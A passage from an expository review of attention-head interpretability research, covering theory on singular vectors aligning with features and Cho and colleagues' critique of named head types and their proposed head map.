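*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) gives some theoretical support for using singular vectors. It proves that if a head learns to attend whenever one feature is present at the current token and another at the earlier one, its QK circuit ends up with a single pair of directions. These line up exactly with the two features if the model's features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximately if the features overlap only a little. In a small simulated model, a head that had to learn 20 such pairs also kept them separate.

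However, the method is limited because singular vectors of the same kind are always at right angles, even when the model's features are not. If a head uses features that overlap substantially, at least some of its singular vectors will be blends of features.

### The dispute over named head types

Cho and colleagues object to the usual way of studying heads, in which a researcher picks a task, finds the heads that matter for it and names them after what they did. They argue that this produces an "ever-growing but discrete dictionary". The dictionary gives each head one name, although many have several roles, and it does not show how types of head are related. They compare the method to describing a gas by following its molecules one at a time.

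The researchers would prefer general laws, and they propose that words with a specific meaning, such as "Newton", act as sources of information, while vaguer words, such as "he", absorb it from the context. To test this, they measured how much each of 800 words changed a model's answers to 150 questions. They then placed every word in the same 128 sentences and compared its vectors. The words that affected the answers most also tended to have vectors that varied least between sentences, which suggests that they took in less from the words around them. More informative words also matched the heads' strongest key and value directions better, so heads should tend to read from them.

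That regularity is useful, but it describes an average over many heads and words, so it does not predict that L11H25 will attend from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". Cho and colleagues need a separate principle of selectivity to cover such cases.

The criticism of names is strongest for labels based on a single task, such as L7H9's. "Induction head" is easier to defend because it refers to a behaviour that researchers can measure in any model on random tokens. A head with a high induction score can also do other things, so the name is useful as long as nobody takes it for a complete description.

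The alternative does not shorten the list either. Taking three directions of each of four kinds, and reading each direction both ways, gives 24 possible descriptions per head, or 12,288 for the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B.

Cho and colleagues hope to replace the list with a map on which each head is a point and similar heads lie close together. They calculated the distance between every two heads from their strongest pair of query and key directions, then compared these distances with the heads' attention patterns. Nearby heads tended to have more similar patterns, but the correlation was slight. It was statistically significant, but with more than 130,000 pairs of heads, even a very weak relationship would be. A head's place on the map is therefore not yet much help in predicting where it will attend.
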